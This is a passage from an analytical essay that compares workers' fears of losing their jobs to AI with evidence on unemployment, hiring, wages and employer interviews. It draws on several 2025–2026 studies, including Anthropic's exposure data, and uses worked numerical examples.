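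The Public Record doesn't contradict the surveys in which users worry more, because someone can be relaxed about AI and the economy yet think their own job is at risk. Anthropic's June survey doesn't contradict them either, because it compared ways of using Claude. Makridis and EIG could also both be right. Makridis compared frequent users with occasional ones, whereas EIG combined the two and compared them with people who don't use AI. For example, worry could be highest among non-users, lowest among occasional users and in between among frequent users.

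The results of EIG and of Hartley and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both asked American workers about their own jobs and compared AI users with non-users, but they got opposite results. EIG counted people who use AI only in private life, about 28% of its sample, as users, while Hartley and colleagues would count them as non-users. If EIG's 18-point gap is a simple difference, about 36% of its non-users and 18% of its users saw a threat to their career. Counting the private users as non-users would reverse EIG's result only if fewer than about 9% of them saw a threat, compared with more than 24% of people who use AI at work. Such a large difference between the two groups seems unlikely.

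The questions' wording is a better explanation. EIG made respondents choose whether AI was a threat to their career, an opportunity or neither. Someone who expects AI to improve their work, but sees a 25% chance that they will lose their job to it, would probably choose "opportunity". The same person would raise the average in the other survey. This combination is realistic, since concern and excitement rose together among Noy and Zhang's participants. Asking the same workers both questions would show whether the wording explains the conflict.

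Even if users do see a higher risk to their jobs, their own use explains only part of the difference between occupations. Hartley and colleagues found a 5-point gap in perceived risk between the more and the less exposed half of workers. At 3.2 points per ten hours, extra use could produce that gap only if people in the more exposed half used AI over 15 hours a week more than the others, three times the median user's total. If the share of users were also 20 points higher in the more exposed half, the 7-point gap between users and non-users would add 1.4 points. Most of the 5 points must then come from things that people in an occupation share whether or not they use AI, such as the nature of their tasks, their employers' plans or news about their profession.

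## Whether the worry matches what has happened to jobs

Workers may worry about their jobs because of what AI does to their tasks, what their employer plans or what they read about their profession. In each case they could be right or wrong. Checking this requires evidence on layoffs, hiring and unemployment, as well as a definition of being right, because fears can match events in two ways.

Ranking accuracy means that the more worried occupations lose more jobs. Level accuracy means that the rate of job loss people fear matches the actual rate. Here is an invented example with three occupations of equal size:

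| Occupation | Workers who expect to lose their job | Actual losses, case A | Actual losses, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Accountants | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Teachers | 3% | 1% | 12% |
| All three | 7% | 2.3% | 7% |

In case A, people expect three times as many job losses as occur, but the order of occupations is right. In case B, they expect exactly the overall rate that occurs, but the order is reversed.

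The April analysis is only evidence about how occupations rank. Perceived job threat is the share of people in an occupation who brought up a threat, so a rate of 8% is not a forecast that 8% of the occupation's jobs will disappear. Testing whether people expect the right amount of job loss requires a survey that asked them to estimate it.

The agreement between worry and Claude usage doesn't show that the worry is accurate in either sense, because the same use of AI can go with fewer jobs, as many jobs or more. Suppose a firm writes 100 reports a year at ten hours each, and AI halves the time per report. If clients still want 100 reports, the firm needs half as many hours of work. If lower prices raise orders to 200, it needs as many hours as before, and at 250 orders it needs 25% more. The occupation's observed exposure could be identical in all three cases, and its workers could be equally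 worried. US projections show slightly slower growth for more exposed occupations, but these are forecasts, as the workers' worries are.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

In their March 2026 paper, which introduced observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory looked for actual job losses. They chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a fall in job advertisements may be offset by new openings in a related role. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of households in which unemployed people report their previous job.

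They compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with the 30% of workers whose occupations score zero. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the gap between two groups changes after an event, in this case the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If unemployment rose from 3% to 4% among exposed workers and from 5% to 5.5% among the others, the increase associated with exposure would be half a percentage point. Any rise that both groups share cancels out, which removes most of the effect of a recession but would also remove any harm that AI did to both groups equally.

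Unemployment rose slightly in the exposed group relative to the other group, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero. In a July essay, McCrory argued that AI had still caused no material rise in US unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, described this argument as in sharp tension with the repeated warnings of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

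The March test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have detected either of two scenarios that Anthropic describes. If employers laid off the most exposed tenth of all workers, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%. A white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession would double unemployment in that quarter from 3% to 6%. The result is good evidence that nothing on that scale has happened.

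It is much weaker evidence against the more modest worry that people voiced in the interviews. Take the illustration in which 7.8% of the most exposed quarter and 2.6% of the least exposed quarter perceived a threat. Suppose that exactly those people lost their jobs, spread evenly over two years, and that each needed three months to find another. At any one time, the gap in unemployment between the two groups would be only about 0.65 percentage points wider than before (5.2 × 3 ÷ 24). The test would probably have missed a change that small, even though everyone who voiced a threat would have been right.

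### Hiring at the start of a career

The only sign of harm in the March paper was among young people. Unemployment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was flat, so Massenkoff and McCrory looked at hiring instead. They used the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people in consecutive months, to count how many reported a job they hadn't had the month before.

About 2% of young workers started a job in a zero-exposure occupation each month, a rate that remained stable. From 2024, the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, that rate was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. The chart first showed the reverse because Anthropic had swapped the labels of the two groups. TechInformed reports that the company corrected this on 8 March.

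Massenkoff and McCrory call the 14% fall "just barely statistically significant", which means its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 28%, so the true fall could be negligible. Young people who didn't start exposed jobs may also have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to education. Surveys record job changes less reliably than whether someone has a job.

Better data point the same way. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied employment by age using records from the payroll company ADP. In 2025 they reported that employment had fallen 6% to 16% among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, mainly because hiring had slowed. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, notes that the Stanford researchers leave open how much of the weakness in young people's employment is due to AI.

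A weak labour market could also be to blame, because it usually hurts newcomers first. But it would usually hurt them in every occupation, and young people kept starting zero-exposure jobs at the same rate.

In the April analysis, Anthropic found that early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to perceive a threat to their job, and correctly noted that this fits the evidence on hiring. But almost nobody in these studies lost a job. Suppose a company has 100 junior analysts, of whom 30 leave or move up each year, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If AI lets it hire only 15, it will have 85 juniors after a year without dismissing anyone. But 15 graduates who would have been hired there will not be, and the 85 juniors will see fewer openings if other companies do the same.

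Unemployment figures for the occupation could miss all of this. Many of the graduates have never had a job, so they have no previous occupation to be counted under, and others stop looking and no longer count as unemployed. A junior analyst who senses that the profession is closing to new entrants may therefore be right even if the unemployment rate stays flat.

Falling hiring doesn't match the worry exactly, because perceived job threat concerns the job a person already has. It supports pessimism about someone's prospects more than the claim that AI is replacing their current job.

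Anthropic's career stages are also rough. Claude placed several people in the early-career group because they mentioned homework, and many in the senior group because they ran a business or took part in hiring. Business owners have no employer who can dismiss them, so including them may make the senior group look less worried than senior employees are. Students may have no job for AI to threaten, which would lower the rate of worry in the early-career group. These two errors would skew the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

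Early-career workers may have another reason to worry more. Among interviewees who identified who benefited from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

### What employers describe

Employers know whom they decided not to hire, which household surveys can't record. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, Nathan Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. The companies included start-ups, century-old firms, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the companies for variety and stress that they don't represent the economy.

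Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating someone's job. Ten said AI had led them to hire more, mainly to introduce the tools. Neely reports that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

One company gave an AI agent the job of checking whether documents met its rules for approval, and then cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. At another, executives had become able to query the databases on their own, so the company saw no more need for junior analysts. Neither case would appear in the statistics as a lost job.

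An obvious weakness of these accounts is that nobody can observe how many people a company would have hired without AI. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), but without AI it might never have grown enough to need them. AI is also a more flattering explanation for slow hiring than weak sales, especially in an interview with the company that supplies the AI. The two-thirds figure is probably too high for US companies in general, many of which use AI much less than Anthropic's customers do.

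The interviews also revealed losses that US layoff figures would miss. Huxiu reports that nine companies had cut outsourcing, such as software development, customer service and legal work. Faisal adds that offshore contractors were hit hardest. This matters for the April finding because most of the respondents lived outside North America. If an American company replaces a customer service contractor in Manila with AI, the contractor was right to worry, even though no American has lost a job. Nearly all the evidence on outcomes comes from rich countries, while Anthropic's June survey found more concern about job loss in lower-income ones.

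In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hiring as AI agents took on more work. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

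Over the same period, the junior share of existing technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. This doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs, because Anthropic also tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors doubled, for example from 21 out of 100 to 42 out of 300. A company with the same fall in junior share but no growth would have a third fewer juniors.

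Anthropic suggests that its hiring may be an early sign of what other employers will do, but few of them will triple in a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the framing of Anthropic's report and the motives behind it, as the company was preparing a possible stock market listing. A company that sells AI agents gains if investors believe that agents can replace junior staff. The hiring figures could still be correct, but they are a poor basis for predicting what an ordinary employer will do.

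Employers could also respond by paying people less. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's usage data to identify the highly exposed ones. They detected no effect on employment, but found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023.

The declines don't match the order of worry in the interviews, although they might vindicate people who feared that AI would make their job worse. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo, found the largest decline, 24.3%, among service workers and no significant effect among top earners. Software engineers were among the more worried, and most of them are well paid.

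### A one-in-five chance

Hartley and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the level of worry is accurate, because they asked US workers for a probability. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Among those who used AI at work, many put their risk close to zero, but 10% put it above 50%, which pulls the average up.

For comparison, the researchers give two figures on job loss for any reason:

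| What it measures | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' estimate of losing their job to generative AI | Two years | 20% |
| Workers' estimate of losing their job for any reason (New York Fed survey, 2024) | One year | 13% |
| Actual job loss for any reason (US Census Bureau survey) | One year | 16% |

The rates cover different periods, so they need converting before they can be compared. If 16% of workers lose their jobs each year and the risk is the same for everyone, about 29% lose a job at least once in two years (1 − 0.84²). For workers to be right about AI, it would have to cause about two thirds as many job losses as all causes together normally do.

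Hartley and colleagues conclude that the feared 20% slightly exceeds the two-year rate of job loss from all causes. This is hard to reconcile with their figure of 16% for one year. The two-year rate could be below 20% only if at least three quarters of the people who lost a job in the second year had also lost one in the first. Elsewhere they put workers' estimated chance of losing their job for any reason at 16% to 18% a year, rather than 13%. The feared loss from AI is large against any of these baselines, but it is safer to describe it as about two thirds of ordinary job loss than as more than all of it.

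Workers' answers also fit poorly together. A 20% risk from AI over two years is roughly 10.6% a year. If the total risk is 13% a year, only about 2.4 percentage points remain for other causes, such as bankruptcies, bad managers and failed products. The two surveys questioned different people, and worry about AI grew between them, but the 20% is probably also partly a result of asking about one vivid cause, which leads people to overrate it. People are much more accurate when asked about job loss in general, and their estimate of 13% was close to the actual 16%.

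To see whether the losses had begun, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Instead of sorting occupations into two groups, their main analysis treated each as having received a larger or smaller dose of AI. They measured the dose by theoretical exposure, then converted it into the share of workers they would expect to use AI in an occupation with that exposure. For every ten points of expected use, they estimated the following:

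- Job postings fell by 2.7%, with a standard error of 2.7. The data rule out a fall of more than about 8%.
- The share of employed people who became unemployed in a given month, normally about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 points, with a standard error of 0.12. The data rule out a rise of more than about 0.37 points.

Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out". That conclusion is fair for mass layoffs, which would have been visible. But over two years, the upper limit of 0.37 points a month adds up to almost 9 points, and even the central estimate adds up to more than 3.

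Workers in the more exposed half of occupations saw a risk only 5 points higher than workers in the less exposed half. If those halves differ by about ten points of expected AI use, the data are consistent with either no extra job loss in the more exposed occupations or as much as their workers feared. It is therefore largely unclear whether workers correctly judged which occupations face more risk.

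Replacing theoretical exposure with Anthropic's score changes only the result for job postings, which then fall by 11% for every ten points of expected use. This is significant at the 1% level, while the effects on layoffs remain indistinguishable from zero. In terms of the score itself, an occupation lost about 11% of its postings relative to one with 40 points less observed exposure. Hartley and colleagues conclude that their null results hold with an alternative exposure measure, but this is true only of layoffs.

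The link between higher usage scores and falling job postings is the closest thing to direct evidence that workers' worry ranks occupations accurately, since worry rises with the same score. The researchers distrust this link because companies under pressure to cut labour costs may push hardest for AI, which would make usage high where hiring was already weak. The dates support their caution. The postings data end in February 2025, but Anthropic built its score from Claude traffic in August and November of that year, so the usage was recorded after the fall it is supposed to explain. A slump in software hiring with other causes would also produce the same result, because programmers score so highly.

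A more direct test would compare how occupations rank by worry with how they rank by job loss. Hartley and colleagues publish average fears for some occupations, but most of these had very few respondents. Cashiers who use AI put their risk at 33.7% on average, compared with 26.4% for software and web developers. This would be a remarkable reversal, but the survey included only 23 cashiers in total.

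The timing also limits how well we can judge the level of worry. Most of the workers who gave a probability did so between early 2025 and March 2026, looking two years ahead, but the layoff data end in November 2025, before any of those two-year periods had finished. Hartley and colleagues can say that large losses hadn't started by then, but not that the forecasts were wrong.

McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, a summary of the consultancy's global survey, compares forecasts from organizations, rather than workers, with what happened. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Expected cuts were therefore more than twice as common as reported ones. Since these respondents make staffing decisions, it is plausible that workers, who know less about those decisions, also overestimate job losses. The share of respondents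 expecting reductions over the next year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

### From one's own tasks to unemployment

People seem to treat AI's ability to do their own work as a sign of what will happen to jobs in general. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that people who expect AI to do more of their work also expect higher unemployment. The study surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

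Employed US adults thought on average that AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's employees thought 75%. But the link between this expectation and the unemployment they predicted was very similar in both groups. The researchers infer that the groups share a view of how the labour market works but differ in their experience of what AI can do.

This helps explain why worry can follow usage so closely. If most people reason from "AI can do my tasks" to "there will be fewer jobs", occupations where AI visibly does more of the work will have more worried people, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Anthropic's employees reason the same way, but they can know the technology well without knowing how much work customers will pay for. Anthropic itself is a counterexample so far, since it tripled in size while its agents took over much of the work.

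The link may also arise simply because people who are impressed by AI in general tend to give high answers to both questions. Sacher and colleagues also asked about unemployment across the economy, and a person can expect that to be high while feeling that their own job is safe.

### Early signal or reaction to what people can see

Workers could be correctly anticipating job losses that have not happened yet. A company that needs fewer people will usually stop hiring before it dismisses anyone because, as Neely points out, a hiring freeze requires no announcement or consultation. If AI is going to eliminate jobs, the first sign should be fewer openings in exposed occupations, especially for beginners. Researchers have found this in the United States. Workers also see how AI affects their tasks months before any effect appears in payroll data, and their growing alarm in Gallup's polls could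 reflect this.

The other possibility is that people are reacting to the work they see AI do, and that the job losses they expect never happen. An operations manager in the company interviews woke at three in the morning worrying about her career and asked Claude how to stand out enough that AI couldn't take over all her work. Her company was one of 58 in the interviews, and only two of them described someone losing a job because a position was eliminated. The employers mostly used AI to produce more. According to Huxiu, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised output and 19% cut costs. Someone in her position can learn a lot about what AI can do while learning very little about whether her employer will want people to do less of the work.

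The first reading is better supported for people at the start of their careers, though the evidence concerns jobs they may not get rather than jobs they have. The hiring data show no comparable sign for established workers, and the layoff data are too imprecise to settle the question. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who expect a layoff cut their spending before it happens, so the worry can leave a household worse off even if the layoff never comes.

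If worry is an early signal of job loss, the occupations whose workers were most worried in 2025 should lose more jobs over the following years than their earlier trends would suggest. If worry is instead a reaction to visible AI use, it should keep rising as AI spreads, even in occupations where employment does not fall. The first of the two-year forecasts that Hartley and colleagues collected reach their target date in early 2027.
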